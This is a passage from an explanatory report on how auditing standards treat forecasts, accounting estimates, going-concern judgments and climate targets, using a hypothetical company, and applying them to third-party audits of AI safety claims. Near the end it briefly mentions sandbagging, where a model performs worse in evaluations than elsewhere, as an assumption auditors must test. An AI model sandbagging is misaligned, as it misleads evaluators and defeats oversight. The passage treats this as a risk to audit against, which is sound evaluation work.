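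Most of the work at Larkfield would go into the assumptions. The auditor would compare the assumed 90% renewal rate with past rates, check how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were, and ask whether it has the staff and computers to serve 460 customers. Under ISAE 3400, the auditor concentrates on the assumptions that affect the result most. If only 80% of customers renewed, Larkfield would lose $1.2 million of revenue, and a 10% price cut would cost it about the same. Signing 60 new customers instead of the expected 100 would cost only $0.6 million, so the auditor can accept weaker evidence for that assumption. If the auditor is due to report in March, the January renewals will already have happened, and the auditor can check the forecast's most important assumption against invoices.

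Checking the preparation is much easier. The auditor redoes the arithmetic and checks that Larkfield uses the same price and customer numbers throughout. If Larkfield had charged the new customers for a full year in its spreadsheet, the total would be $13.8 million, and the auditor could be certain it was wrong without knowing anything about next year.

The standards are less strict about hypothetical assumptions. For the projection with the second data centre, the auditor would have to be satisfied that the loan fits the projection's purpose and that there is no reason to think it clearly unrealistic, but would not need evidence that the bank will lend the money. They would also check that Larkfield had included the loan's consequences in the projection. IFAC gives the example of a company that assumes sales beyond its factory's capacity, and must then include the cost of a bigger factory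 or of subcontractors.

An auditor should refuse the job, or withdraw from it, if the assumptions are clearly unrealistic or if the auditor believes the information will be inappropriate for its intended use. The auditor must also consider how far ahead the forecast looks, because assumptions become more speculative as the period lengthens. The forecast should stop where the managers no longer have a reasonable basis for their assumptions, which depends on the business. A company launching a new product might forecast only a short period, split into weeks or months, while one whose sole business is owning a property on a long lease could reasonably look much further ahead. Larkfield might well publish a one-year forecast followed by a five-year projection, a combination the standard expressly allows.

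#### Why the assurance is only "moderate"

IFAC reasons that auditors may find evidence for a forecast's assumptions, but that this evidence, unlike an invoice or a bank statement, is itself mostly about the future and therefore speculative. Auditors are therefore not in a position to give an opinion on whether the company will achieve its forecast results. They may also find it difficult to satisfy themselves enough to say positively that the assumptions are free of material misstatement. So they give only a "moderate" level of assurance that the assumptions are reasonable, and they report it in negative form. This corresponds to limited assurance in ISAE 3000. It differs from "moderate assurance" on Brundage and colleagues' scale for AI audits, where the sample conclusion for that level is positive.

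The next sentence of the standard allows an exception. Auditors who judge that they have reached "an appropriate level of satisfaction" are not precluded from expressing positive assurance on the assumptions, so the international rule is a strong default rather than a ban. But IFAC doesn't explain what level of satisfaction is appropriate. Its list of what a report should contain includes a statement of negative assurance on the assumptions, with no alternative, and both of its specimen reports are worded that way. An auditor who used the exception would have to write their own wording and be ready to defend it.

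It might apply, for example, to a landlord with one long lease. The tenant has signed, the lease fixes the rent, and the main risk is that the tenant fails to pay. Larkfield's price assumption is a bit like this, since most customers have already agreed to the price, but its assumption about new customers is nothing like it.

#### The two-part report

The standard report on a forecast words its conclusion about the assumptions more cautiously than its conclusion about the preparation. The auditor writes that, having examined the evidence, "nothing has come to our attention which causes us to believe" that the assumptions do not provide a reasonable basis for the forecast. The auditor then writes that "in our opinion" the company has prepared the forecast properly on the basis of the assumptions and presented it in line with the relevant accounting rules. A reader can therefore be highly confident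 that $12.3 million follows from 90%, 100 and $30,000, but only moderately confident in those three numbers.

For a projection, the auditor includes the hypothetical assumption in the conclusion. For example, they might say they found nothing to suggest that the assumptions fail to provide a reasonable basis for the projection, assuming that the bank grants the loan. They also state the projection's purpose and warn readers that it may not be suitable for other purposes.

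### The American standards: AT 301 and AT-C 305

American auditors use the same wording for everything. The best example is AT 301, *Financial Forecasts and Projections*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. AT 301 began as a standard of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, and applies to reports dated June 2001 or later.

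The full service under AT 301 is an "examination". The auditor evaluates how the company prepared the forecast, the support for its assumptions, and whether the presentation follows the AICPA's guidelines. The report then gives a single opinion that the forecast conforms to the guidelines "and the underlying assumptions provide a reasonable basis for management's forecast". The wording does not express less confidence in the assumptions than in the presentation.

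American auditors mean this to be a strong statement. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, said in a comment letter to the PCAOB that an examination aims at reasonable assurance, the same level as in an audit of financial statements (CAQ, 2022). On that account, Larkfield's auditor would be as sure that the 90% renewal rate has a reasonable basis as they would be that last year's accounts are fair.

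Auditors under the PCAOB standard, however, are sure of a claim that is a little looser than the one made in an audit of past accounts. An auditor of past accounts asks whether the figures contain errors large enough to matter to a reader. For forecasts, the PCAOB wants auditors to judge this in light of the "expected range of reasonableness" of the information, and warns that users should not expect the precision of historical figures. If any renewal rate from 86% to 92% would be reasonable for Larkfield, the auditor only has to be highly confident that 90% belongs in that range. IFAC, by contrast, says the difficulty for the auditor is showing that the assumptions are free of material misstatement, a phrase familiar from audits of past accounts. That may explain some of the gap between the two standards, but not all of it, because auditors under both report on whether the assumptions provide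 a "reasonable basis", with different degrees of confidence.

#### Who may read a projection

The PCAOB is stricter than IFAC about projections. AT 301 divides readers by whether they can ask the company questions. Larkfield's bank is negotiating a loan directly with the company, so the bank can question the figures and bargain over the terms. Someone who buys a bond based on the offer document can do neither. The PCAOB reasons that the most useful information for such a reader is what the company expects to happen, so it considers only a forecast appropriate for general use.

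Auditors must not let a company use their name on a projection if they believe it will reach the wider public, unless the projection supplements a forecast. Larkfield could show its bank a projection that assumes the new data centre. The auditor's opinion would be "given" that assumption, and the report would include a paragraph restricting its use to Larkfield and the bank. Larkfield could use the auditor's name on the same projection in the offer document only if the projection supplemented a forecast.

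A similar restriction applies to incomplete forecasts. If Larkfield published only its revenue forecast, that would be a "partial presentation", which the PCAOB considers ordinarily unsuitable for general use. The example therefore has Larkfield forecast its full accounts, even though only the revenue matters here.

#### Lower rungs and newer rules

AT 301 also covers a much weaker service called a compilation, in which the accountant helps assemble the forecast from the company's assumptions, reads it, and checks that it isn't obviously inappropriate. The accountant must state that they express no opinion "or any other form of assurance". An accountant who is not independent of the company can do this work if they disclose that. A careless reader who sees an accounting firm's letter attached to a forecast could easily mistake one service for the other.

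The AICPA has since rewritten its standards, and AICPA (2017) lists AT-C 305, *Prospective Financial Information*, in a recodified set known as SSAE No. 18. According to a chapter of Wiley's 2018 guide for auditors, *AT-C 305 Prospective Financial Information*, the section covers examinations and agreed-upon procedures but not compilations. In agreed-upon procedures, an accountant carries out checks that the client has specified and reports the findings without a conclusion. Since AT-C 305 keeps the examination, which gives reasonable assurance, the American position on the level of assurance carries over. The wording of the opinion may have changed, so an auditor working under AT-C 305 should take it from that standard, not from AT 301.

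### The Australian standard: ASAE 3450

Australia's standard-setter, a government board called the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), wrote its own rules because companies there often need an auditor's report when they raise money. AUASB's *Assurance Engagements involving Corporate Fundraisings and/or Prospective Financial Information* (2012), or ASAE 3450, applied to reporting periods beginning before December 15, 2022. AUASB (2022) reissued it under the same title. The rules described here come from the 2012 version, so an Australian auditor would now have to check them against the newer one.

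The AUASB splits a forecast into three elements and sets the permitted assurance for each:

- On the assumptions, the auditor may give limited assurance only.
- On whether the company prepared the forecast on the basis of those assumptions and its stated accounting policies, the auditor may give limited or reasonable assurance.
- On whether the forecast itself is unreasonable, the auditor may give limited assurance only.

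Before settling the terms of the work, the auditor must get the company's directors to accept the kind of assurance they will receive on each element. For the preparation of the forecast, the choice depends on the terms of the engagement and the evidence available. For the assumptions there is no choice, because the AUASB rules out a positive conclusion, which IFAC discourages but allows.

The AUASB gives nearly the same reason as IFAC, that evidence for assumptions is future-oriented and speculative, "as distinct from being factually supportable". It concludes that the auditor cannot give any assurance on the reasonableness of the assumptions, but may be able to give limited assurance on whether they provide "reasonable grounds" for the forecast. It defines reasonable grounds as a sufficient objective foundation. The test comes from Australian company law, which treats a forecast in a public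 document as misleading if it lacks reasonable grounds.

At Larkfield, the auditor would report on whether Larkfield has solid support for its 90% figure, such as three years of renewals at about that rate, and not on whether 90% is a sensible number to expect. That evidence is already in Larkfield's files, so it is a little odd that the AUASB still allows only limited assurance on this point.

The conclusion on the forecast as a whole has no counterpart in the other two standards, where the auditor reports only on the assumptions taken together. It could be useful when every assumption is defensible alone but the combination isn't. Suppose that 90% renewals, 100 new customers and a price of $30,000 were each the best result Larkfield had managed in five years, and that 87%, 85 and $29,000 were typical. Larkfield could point to a precedent for every figure. But the typical figures give revenue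 of about $11.3 million, and the company would reach $12.3 million only if it matched all three of its best results in the same year. An auditor might accept each assumption and still hesitate to report that nothing suggested the total was unreasonable. An auditor using ISAE 3400 or AT 301 could raise the same objection when judging whether the assumptions had a "reasonable basis", but they would have to think of it themselves.

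The AUASB also wants a limited-assurance report to describe the auditor's work more fully. A reasonable-assurance report can follow standard wording and only summarize the procedures, because readers can assume the auditor gathered enough evidence. Readers of a limited-assurance report can't understand the conclusion without knowing what the auditor did. So the auditor describes the procedures in more detail, may mention some they did not perform, and states that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. They must not overstate or embellish the work.

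### The three reports side by side

If Larkfield's evidence holds up, its auditor would report as follows.

| Question about the $12.3 million | IFAC, ISAE 3400 | PCAOB, AT 301 | AUASB, ASAE 3450 (2012) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are the assumptions (90%, 100, $30,000) a reasonable basis? | Limited assurance: we found nothing to suggest that they are not. Positive wording possible if the auditor is satisfied enough | Reasonable assurance: in our opinion, they are | Limited assurance: we found nothing to suggest that they lack reasonable grounds |
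| Did Larkfield prepare and present the forecast properly? | In our opinion, yes | In our opinion, it follows the AICPA's guidelines | Limited or reasonable assurance, as agreed beforehand |
| Is the forecast as a whole unreasonable? | No separate conclusion | No separate conclusion | Limited assurance: we found nothing to suggest that it is |
| Will revenue be $12.3 million? | No opinion | No opinion | No opinion |
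| Could the auditor report on the data-centre projection? | Yes, with its purpose stated and a warning against other uses | Yes, for Larkfield and its bank only | Yes, but not in a public document, and with no assurance on the loan itself |

The largest disagreement is in the first row. IFAC and the AUASB base the lower level on the kind of evidence that exists about the future, not on the hours auditors spend collecting it, so the AUASB's auditor can't reach a positive opinion by checking more contracts. The PCAOB's auditor looks at much the same evidence and gives a positive opinion. Professional standard-setters have not settled whether the argument for a ceiling is sound.

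### When an assumption fails

Now suppose that a reseller that brought in 60 of Larkfield's 400 customers signed with a rival in November and is taking all 60 with it. At most 340 customers can renew. If 90% of them do, revenue will be about $10.7 million, roughly 13% below the forecast. Larkfield's managers know this and refuse to change the forecast.

If even one significant assumption does not provide a reasonable basis for the forecast, ISAE 3400 requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion or withdraw, and AT 301 requires an adverse opinion. The PCAOB's specimen report describes a company very like Larkfield. The company's forecast sales include defence contracts at their current level, although the contracts are about to expire, no new ones are under negotiation, and the government has already hired another supplier. The auditor explains this in a separate paragraph and concludes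 that the assumptions do not provide a reasonable basis for the forecast.

An auditor of past accounts can often give a milder, qualified opinion that the accounts are fair "except for" a stated problem. The PCAOB bars that wording for an unreasonable assumption in a forecast, because readers would find the result difficult to interpret. If the auditor of past accounts objects to the value of some unsold stock, a reader can usually correct the total. In a forecast, the numbers depend on each other. If fewer customers renewed, Larkfield would also spend less on computers, need fewer support staff, pay less tax and perhaps miss a loan payment. A bondholder told that the assumptions are reasonable "except for the renewal rate" would have to rebuild the whole forecast.

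An auditor can still give an "except for" opinion for some faults in presentation. If Larkfield left its accounting policies out of the document, an American auditor could qualify the opinion and still find the assumptions reasonable. But if Larkfield left out a significant assumption, the PCAOB would require an adverse opinion, and an auditor should not examine a forecast that discloses none of its assumptions. IFAC gives auditors more latitude. They can choose between a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion and withdrawal when disclosure is inadequate, for example because the company doesn't explain what happens if a highly sensitive assumption turns out wrong.

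The Australian rules are less clear. AUASB allows a qualified conclusion if a problem is material but not pervasive, meaning that it matters but doesn't affect the whole forecast, and an adverse conclusion only if the problem is both. But another paragraph requires an adverse conclusion whenever the company refuses to correct a material misstatement, which seems to cover Larkfield's refusal.

The Australian standard also has a remedy that the other two lack. If an assumption lacks supporting evidence and the auditor finds no reasonable grounds for it, the auditor reclassifies it as hypothetical. If the assumption is also material, the forecast becomes a projection, which the Australian rules don't allow in a public document. Larkfield would then have to fix the renewal rate or drop the figures from its bond offer.

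Sometimes the auditor can't tell whether an assumption is good. Suppose it's unsettled whether the reseller will stay, and Larkfield won't let the auditor see the correspondence. An American auditor would disclaim, which means giving no opinion. An auditor under ISAE 3400 would disclaim or withdraw, and an Australian auditor would disclaim if the possible effects were pervasive. The PCAOB's specimen disclaimer concerns a company that expects 23% of its net income to come from another business in which it holds a stake. That business hasn't prepared a forecast, so the auditor can't evaluate the 23% and gives no opinion on any of the company's forecast.

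Auditors under ISAE 3400 and ASAE 3450 can therefore be more definite about bad assumptions than good ones. If they find even one signed contract with a rival, they can state that the renewal rate is unreasonable. If they find none, they can report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the rate is unreasonable.

Bondholders may not see any of these verdicts. IFAC lets the auditor withdraw instead of publishing an adverse opinion. In Australia, the law may prevent a modified conclusion from appearing in a public document, and the auditor then has to consider withholding the report, withdrawing or taking legal advice. Larkfield could also leave the report out. An investor who sees a forecast without an auditor's report can't tell whether the auditor refused, resigned or was never hired.

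The standards also differ on what happens if the reseller leaves after the auditor has signed. In AT 301's specimen report, the auditor disclaims any responsibility to update the report for later events. In Australia, an auditor who learns of such an event before the bonds are issued must discuss it with the company and consider what to do. If the company doesn't deal with it properly, the auditor has to revoke any consent for the report to appear in the offer document. The auditor doesn't have to look for such events, and the duty ends when the bonds are issued. But for those few weeks, Larkfield's investors have some protection that AT 301 doesn't give American investors.

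### What none of them will say

Under all three standards, the auditor declines to state that Larkfield will earn $12.3 million. IFAC's specimen warns that actual results are "likely to be different from the forecast", since expected events frequently don't happen, and that the difference may be material. The PCAOB's wording is that there will "usually" be differences. The AUASB requires a similar statement and has the auditor disclaim responsibility for whether the company can achieve the results.

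The warning is compatible with a positive opinion. If Larkfield earns $11.1 million because a recession arrives in the spring, the auditor may still have been right that the assumptions had a reasonable basis in December. To show that the opinion was wrong, someone would have to examine what the auditor knew, or should have found out, by the day they signed.

The auditor won't promise that a forecast will come true, even if Larkfield claims less by publishing a range. Larkfield could forecast between $11.5 million and $12.5 million, so long as it didn't choose the ends in a biased way, for example by including a high figure that it thought far less likely than the low one. Under both ISAE 3400 and AT 301, the auditor would then have to add that there is no assurance that actual results will fall within the range.

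However, the AUASB notes that a high risk of a significant difference between forecast and outcome may itself call the assumptions into question. If Larkfield were about to launch a product unlike anything on the market, and its revenue could plausibly be $2 million or $40 million, the auditor might doubt that any single figure had reasonable grounds. A warning about uncertainty would not be enough, and Larkfield would have to forecast a shorter period, or call the figures a projection and keep them out of the offer document.

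## How auditors handle estimates, survival forecasts and sustainability targets

Auditors don't often report on forecasts, but they deal with uncertain judgments in every set of yearly accounts. The accounts include estimates, such as how much of the money owed to the company will never be paid, and they are prepared on the assumption that the company will be trading a year later. Auditors still give reasonable assurance on those accounts. Some companies now also pay auditors to examine climate targets for 2030 or 2050. Auditors follow different procedures for estimates, survival assumptions and climate targets than for forecasts, and they word their conclusions differently.

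### Accounting estimates

An accounting estimate is a figure that a company can't measure exactly and has to judge. The IAASB, the international board that wrote ISAE 3000, sets the international rules for auditing these estimates in *ISA 540 (Revised), Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures*, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2019. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB's *AS 2501*.

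Under either standard, the auditor can test how the company made its estimate, develop a separate estimate, or look at what happened after the date of the accounts. Auditors often combine these approaches. According to the IAASB's summary chart, *ISA 540 (Revised) — Requirements*, they must not design their work in a way that favours evidence supporting the company or leaves out evidence against it.

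Suppose that Larkfield's bank has lent $200 million to small businesses. Some of them won't repay, and the bank has to deduct the loss it expects from this year's profit before it knows which borrowers will fail. It expects 3% of the lending to go bad and to recover half of that money, so it sets aside

$200 million × 0.03 × 0.50 = $3.0 million.

The auditor first checks whether the bank's method follows the accounting rules and suits this kind of loan. If the bank changed its method this year, or tried two methods that gave very different results, the auditor needs to know why it chose this one. To test the data, the auditor compares a sample of loans with the bank's records and makes sure that no loans are missing from the total.

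The auditor then identifies the most important assumptions. Under AS 2501, these are typically the ones that greatly affect the result when changed slightly, that the company could easily bias, that rest on data nobody can observe, or that depend on the company's own intentions. Here the 3% matters most, because each extra percentage point of bad loans costs the bank $1 million. The bank based the 3% on the last five years, when the economy was growing. If it also assumed a recession when it valued its office buildings, the two assumptions conflict, and the auditor has to raise this.

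To develop a separate estimate, the auditor might study similar lenders and conclude that 3.5% to 4% of the loans will go bad and that the bank will lose 50% to 60% of each. That gives a range of $3.5 million to $4.8 million. The PCAOB requires that a range include only reasonable outcomes and have enough good evidence behind it, so the auditor can't lower the bottom to $3.0 million just to avoid a dispute with the bank. It probably helps to work out the range before looking closely at the bank's figure. PCAOB staff warned in *Audit Focus*, a guide for firms that audit smaller companies, that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it.

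An auditor who signs December 31 accounts in March can also use evidence from the first months of the new year. A borrower that goes bankrupt in January after missing payments all autumn was already a bad risk on December 31, but a January fire at a healthy borrower's factory is not evidence of its condition in December. PCAOB rules therefore let the auditor use later events only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the date of the accounts, and the later an event occurs, the weaker its link to those conditions.

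The bank's $3.0 million is outside the auditor's range. American auditors treat the gap between the bank's figure and the nearest reasonable one, here $0.5 million, as an error. If the bank raises its figure to $3.5 million, the auditor has no objection to that number on its own.

#### Bias in one direction

Suppose the bank also sets aside $0.6 million for lawsuits, where the auditor's range is $0.6 million to $1.4 million, and values a building at $10.5 million, where the range is $9.5 million to $10.5 million. All three figures are within range, but each is at the end that makes the bank look richer. Compared with the midpoints of the ranges, they add $0.65 million, $0.4 million and $0.5 million to profit, about $1.55 million in total. If the bank reports a profit of $9 million, roughly a sixth of it comes from these choices.

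Auditors must look for this pattern under both standards. The PCAOB has them evaluate bias in individual estimates, in all the estimates together, and in the cumulative effect of changes from year to year. The IAASB's *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches* has them check separately for signs of bias in the choice of method, assumptions and data. A pattern doesn't prove dishonesty, but the auditor has to decide whether the accounts are still fair given all three choices.

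#### Why the opinion covers the accounts as a whole

In a positive opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to affect a reader's decisions. For a bank with a profit of $9 million, an auditor might set the threshold for such errors at 5% of profit, or $450,000. But the range of reasonable estimates for bad loans is $1.3 million wide, nearly three times that threshold. The auditor is highly confident that the allowance is a reasonable estimate under the accounting rules, but can't be as confident that the bank's eventual losses will fall within $450,000 of it.

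This is possible because the accounting rules require the bank to make a reasonable estimate and describe its uncertainty honestly, not to give the true figure. The auditor still needs enough evidence on the allowance itself, however good the evidence on the bank's cash is. But a reader of the opinion can't see how wide the range was, where in it the bank's figure fell, or how hard the auditor found the question. Auditors of listed companies now describe the most difficult matters in the audit in their reports, often including loan losses, but state that they give no separate opinion on those matters.

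### Whether a company will survive the year

Companies normally prepare their accounts on the assumption that they are a "going concern", meaning that they will stay in business. This affects the figures because, for example, a delivery van is worth several more years of use to a company that carries on, but only its second-hand price to one that is closing.

Under ISA 570, the international standard, managers first assess whether the company can carry on for at least 12 months, and the auditor then examines their assessment. The 12 months used to run from the date of the accounts. For periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, a revised standard counts them from the day the company approves the accounts, usually some months later. Ryu and Clifton report in *Changes in auditing/accounting standards and auditor's going concern reporting* that the AICPA made a similar change for American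 audits in 2017.

Suppose Larkfield has lost its reseller's 60 customers, is spending more than it earns, and has to repay a $5 million loan in September. The auditor would rework the managers' monthly cash forecast with fewer renewals and read the loan agreement for terms that Larkfield might breach. If the managers say they can borrow elsewhere or cut staff, the auditor would want evidence, such as a signed offer from a new lender.

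If serious doubt remains, the auditor reports a "material uncertainty" about Larkfield's survival. If Larkfield has explained the problem in its accounts, the auditor still gives a clean opinion on them and adds a separate warning to the report. If Larkfield has hidden the problem, the auditor must give a qualified or adverse opinion.

If the auditor has no such doubt, they conclude in a report under the revised ISA 570 that the company was right to prepare its accounts as a going concern, and state that they have "not identified" a material uncertainty. The first conclusion is positive and the second negative, although both appear in a report that gives reasonable assurance on the accounts. The auditor also states that these conclusions do not guarantee the company's survival.

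#### How often the warnings are right

Auditors don't claim to predict which companies will fail. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021), a review of 172 studies, points out that auditing standards have never required them to. A company may fail soon after receiving a report with no warning about its survival, because of something nobody could have known. Researchers still compare auditors' warnings with bankruptcies, because investors and lenders treat a warning as a prediction.

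Ryu and Clifton looked at 462 US bankruptcies between 1990 and March 2020. In 227 of them (49.1%), the audit report from about 15 months before the filing included a warning. They also report that no study published between 1970 and 2005 had found a rate above 49.8%.

The share of bankruptcies in which the four largest audit firms had given a warning fell from 52.1% in 1989–1996 to 26.5% in 2017–2019, even though standard-setters had widened the duties of both auditors and managers in between. The last figure covers only 34 bankruptcies, nine of them with a warning, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Over the whole period, smaller firms warned in 61.7% of cases and the big four in 42.9%. One explanation from earlier research is that the largest firms' clients tend to be healthier.

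The Dutch record looks worse, but many of the reports are missing. In *Accountability under pressure*, Bosman identified 572 bankruptcies between 2012 and 2020 among organizations that were required to have an audit. Only 62 had filed an audit opinion for the year before they failed, and 39 of those opinions (63%) contained no warning. Most of the others filed nothing for that year. Deloitte, the auditor of the fashion company Mexx, privately warned management in June 2014, more than eight months before the bankruptcy. Mexx then filed unaudited accounts, so outsiders never saw the warning.

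Most companies that get a going concern warning carry on. *Are going concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated…* studied 2,921 American companies that received their first warning between 1999 and 2015, and found that 16.8% entered bankruptcy within a year. Some of the others may have been taken over or broken up. *Going concern opinions*, by the software vendor Ideagen, reports that over 70% of the warnings for the 2025 financial year were repeats, so those companies had survived at least one earlier warning.

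Bosman estimated that 99.26% of Dutch companies whose auditors warned they might not survive did not go bankrupt within 12 months of the date of their accounts. Judging auditors by that figure is a little unfair, because companies often publish their accounts many months into that period. Over 36 months, the share was still 92.16%.

The warnings are still informative. Bankruptcy is rare among audited Dutch organizations, at about 0.31% of audits, so even a good warning system would mostly warn companies that survive. On Bosman's figures, 20 of 2,716 warned companies went bankrupt within 12 months, or 0.74%, against 39 of about 138,000 that had received no warning, or 0.03%. A warned company was roughly 26 times as likely to fail, though the ratio is approximate because the two groups cover slightly different years. The rarity of bankruptcy also makes clean reports look more reliable than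 they are, since an auditor who never warned anybody would have been right more than 99% of the time without providing any useful information.

Auditors also face risks whether or not they warn that a company may fail. According to Geiger and colleagues, an auditor who gives no warning before a failure often faces heavy legal costs and damage to their reputation, while a company that survives a warning is significantly more likely to hire a different auditor for the next year. Some also fear that a warning will itself frighten off lenders and cause the failure. Bosman thinks this effect is probably overstated, since so few warned companies fail.

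### Climate targets and scenarios

Sustainability reports cover subjects such as emissions, working conditions and climate risk. They combine past data, such as last year's emissions, with targets and scenarios. A scenario describes what would happen to the company under certain conditions, such as a given amount of global warming.

The IAASB published ISSA 5000, its standard for assurance on sustainability reports, in November 2024. The text is in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025). The standard applies to periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, though auditors may use it earlier, so there is little experience with it so far. It covers both limited and reasonable assurance. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) equates reasonable assurance, the higher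 level, with the assurance an audit of accounts provides.

As under ISAE 3000, the auditor needs suitable criteria before accepting the work. Criteria set by law, or by a recognized body that consulted openly, are presumed suitable unless something suggests otherwise, but criteria that a company wrote for itself are not.

Suppose Larkfield promises to halve the emissions of its data centres by 2032, from 40,000 tonnes in 2026 to 20,000. It expects to save 15,000 tonnes by buying renewable power and 5,000 by installing more efficient chips. The baseline is a measurement that the auditor can check against electricity bills, but the savings are assumptions about what Larkfield, its suppliers and chip makers will do.

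Auditors start with a more detailed risk assessment for reasonable assurance than for limited assurance. According to a guide with a worked case from the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA, 2026), an auditor giving limited assurance assesses the risk of error for each disclosure, here the target as a whole. For reasonable assurance, the auditor assesses the risk for each assertion within the disclosure, such as that the baseline is accurate, that it includes every data centre, and that Larkfield hasn't counted the same saving twice.

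For limited assurance, the auditor would mainly ask how Larkfield set the target, check that the company applied the criteria properly and used a suitable method consistently, and then consider whether to do more. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also take at least one of the approaches used to audit accounting estimates. They might test Larkfield's method, data and assumptions in depth, work out their own range for the chip savings, or check whether the power supplier has signed since the report's date.

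At both levels, managers must state in writing whether they believe their significant assumptions are appropriate. The auditor must check important statements of this kind against other evidence. Under ISSA 5000, the auditor must also consider whether management's judgments, including those about the future, show signs of bias even if each is reasonable on its own. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement.

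At either level of assurance, the auditor would report on whether Larkfield has prepared its sustainability information in accordance with the criteria in all material respects. The conclusion would be in positive form for reasonable assurance and in negative form for limited assurance. A limited-assurance report would also describe the auditor's work. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) give only an outline for that description, because its content depends on the job.

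Limited assurance covers a wide range of assurance levels. The IAASB asks only that it be meaningful, meaning likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". One auditor might obtain slightly more than that minimum and another almost enough for reasonable assurance, and both would use the same negative wording. ISSA 5000 also allows a combined report, so Larkfield's auditor could give reasonable assurance on last year's emissions and limited assurance on the target.

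ISSA 5000 doesn't rule out reasonable assurance for forward-looking information, whereas the same board's ISAE 3400 normally limits auditors to negative wording about a forecast's assumptions. The two standards call for conclusions about different things. Antonis Diolas, ACCA's head of audit and assurance, says in an ACCA summary of the guide that assurance on targets relates to how a company prepares and discloses them, "not to whether future outcomes will ultimately be achieved". An auditor can be highly confident that Larkfield described its baseline, plans and doubts as the criteria require, and still think it will probably miss the target. If the criteria require only that a company explain its plan, a weak plan would pass as long as the company explained it honestly.

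The European Union has settled on limited assurance for sustainability reports. Its 2022 directive required large companies to obtain limited assurance and the European Commission to consider requiring reasonable assurance later. In February 2026 the EU adopted amendments that dropped the possible move to reasonable assurance and cut the number of companies covered. The Commission had proposed these changes to keep companies' costs down. The EU rule is weak evidence that auditors can't provide more than limited assurance, because cost motivated the choice and the rule also applies limited assurance to last year's emissions, which auditors could check thoroughly.

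### Which model fits which AI claim

The claim that a model is below a capability threshold today most resembles an accounting estimate. The developer can't look up the answer, just as a bank can't look up how much it will lose on bad loans, so it uses a method, data and assumptions to judge it. An auditor can test all three and run separate tests to produce a range. They can also look for bias, for example where a developer stopped its tests early, gave the model few tools and left out the best prompts. Each choice may have a plausible reason, but all of them lower the score.

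Evidence from after the date of the claim may be even more useful here than with a loan. If outsiders find a prompt a month after release that gets the model to do a task, and the developer hasn't changed the model, then it could already do the task on the day of the claim. A new software tool that makes the model more capable is a less clear case. It might be more like the factory fire, depending on whether the claim covered tools of that kind.

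An auditor could accept a developer's estimate and still be unable to accept its claim that the true value is below a threshold. Suppose Larkfield's biology trial puts R, the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, at 1.6, and the auditor's own range is 1.4 to 2.2. If R were a figure in the accounts, 1.6 would be acceptable because it is within the range. But Larkfield claims that R is below 2, and part of the range is above 2. An opinion on this claim would also be an opinion on a single estimate, whereas a bank's allowance for bad loans is one figure among many in its accounts.

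A developer's promises about future actions, such as having stronger safeguards ready before its next model, resemble climate targets. The auditor can report on whether the developer has a basis for the promise and has disclosed what could go wrong. AS 2501 is useful here because some accounting estimates also depend on what a company intends to do. Under that standard, the auditor considers whether the company has carried out its past intentions, what its written plans and minutes show, why it chose this course, and whether it has the money and legal freedom to follow it. If the plan needs outsiders to act, the auditor also considers whether they have committed to doing so.

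A prediction that safeguards will hold for the next year is closer to a going-concern judgment. It covers a fixed period, and the developer would make the first assessment. The auditor would have to warn readers if serious doubt remained, even if the developer had fully followed its own policy. But an accurate warning might lead the developer to fix the safeguards, which would make the warning look like a false alarm.

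Researchers could measure the accuracy of auditors' going-concern warnings only because companies fail often enough to count. Bosman studied 572 bankruptcies. Nobody has a comparable list of AI catastrophes, and waiting for catastrophes to test auditors' warnings would be dangerous. Researchers could learn something from smaller failures, such as successful jailbreaks or missed deadlines for responding to misuse, if each auditor's report specified in advance what would count as a failure and over what period.

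## Testing the assumptions behind a safety claim

Larkfield has now finished its biology trial. Of the 75 volunteers who worked with the model, 18 completed the task. Of the 75 who had only the internet, 11 did. The ratio of the two success rates is

R = (18/75) / (11/75) = 0.240 / 0.147 = 1.64,

which is below the line of 2 in Larkfield's safety framework. The company has also decided that its safeguards may let through at most 1% of attempts to get dangerous help, and its hired testers have made 300 attempts without a success.

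These measurements support Larkfield's claims only if several assumptions hold. The auditor can test those assumptions with procedures that the AUASB wrote for financial forecasts. The auditor lists the assumptions, marks each one as best-estimate or hypothetical, traces it to its source, and redoes the arithmetic. The auditor then checks that the assumptions agree with each other, varies them until the conclusion changes, and compares the company's earlier predictions with what happened.

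### Listing and marking the assumptions

Larkfield's document lists three assumptions for the trial: one about how much the volunteers got out of the model, one about the stand-in task and one about new tools. Under the Australian standard, the auditor has to evaluate whether the company has identified every material assumption, and managers have to confirm in writing that the list is complete. That confirmation is weak evidence because managers can only vouch for assumptions they have noticed.

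So the auditor looks for the rest. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of AI developers, describes a "holistic review" in which outsiders follow a developer's reasoning from test results to conclusion and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. At Larkfield, the auditor would start with the 150 volunteers, work towards the claim about the public, and ask at each step what would make the result misleading. At least four more assumptions turn up:

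- The internet-only volunteers did not quietly use an AI model. If some did, their success rate is too high and R is too low.
- The model was doing its best. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have seen models perform worse in evaluations than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging.
- Larkfield switched off the model's refusals for the trial. If it didn't, R partly measures the safeguards.
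- The person to worry about is a novice working alone. A group with one trained biologist might get much more from the model.

An auditor often finds an unstated assumption by asking a simple question that nobody can answer from the files. If two of Larkfield's staff disagree about whether the refusals were on, the company has been relying on something it never checked.

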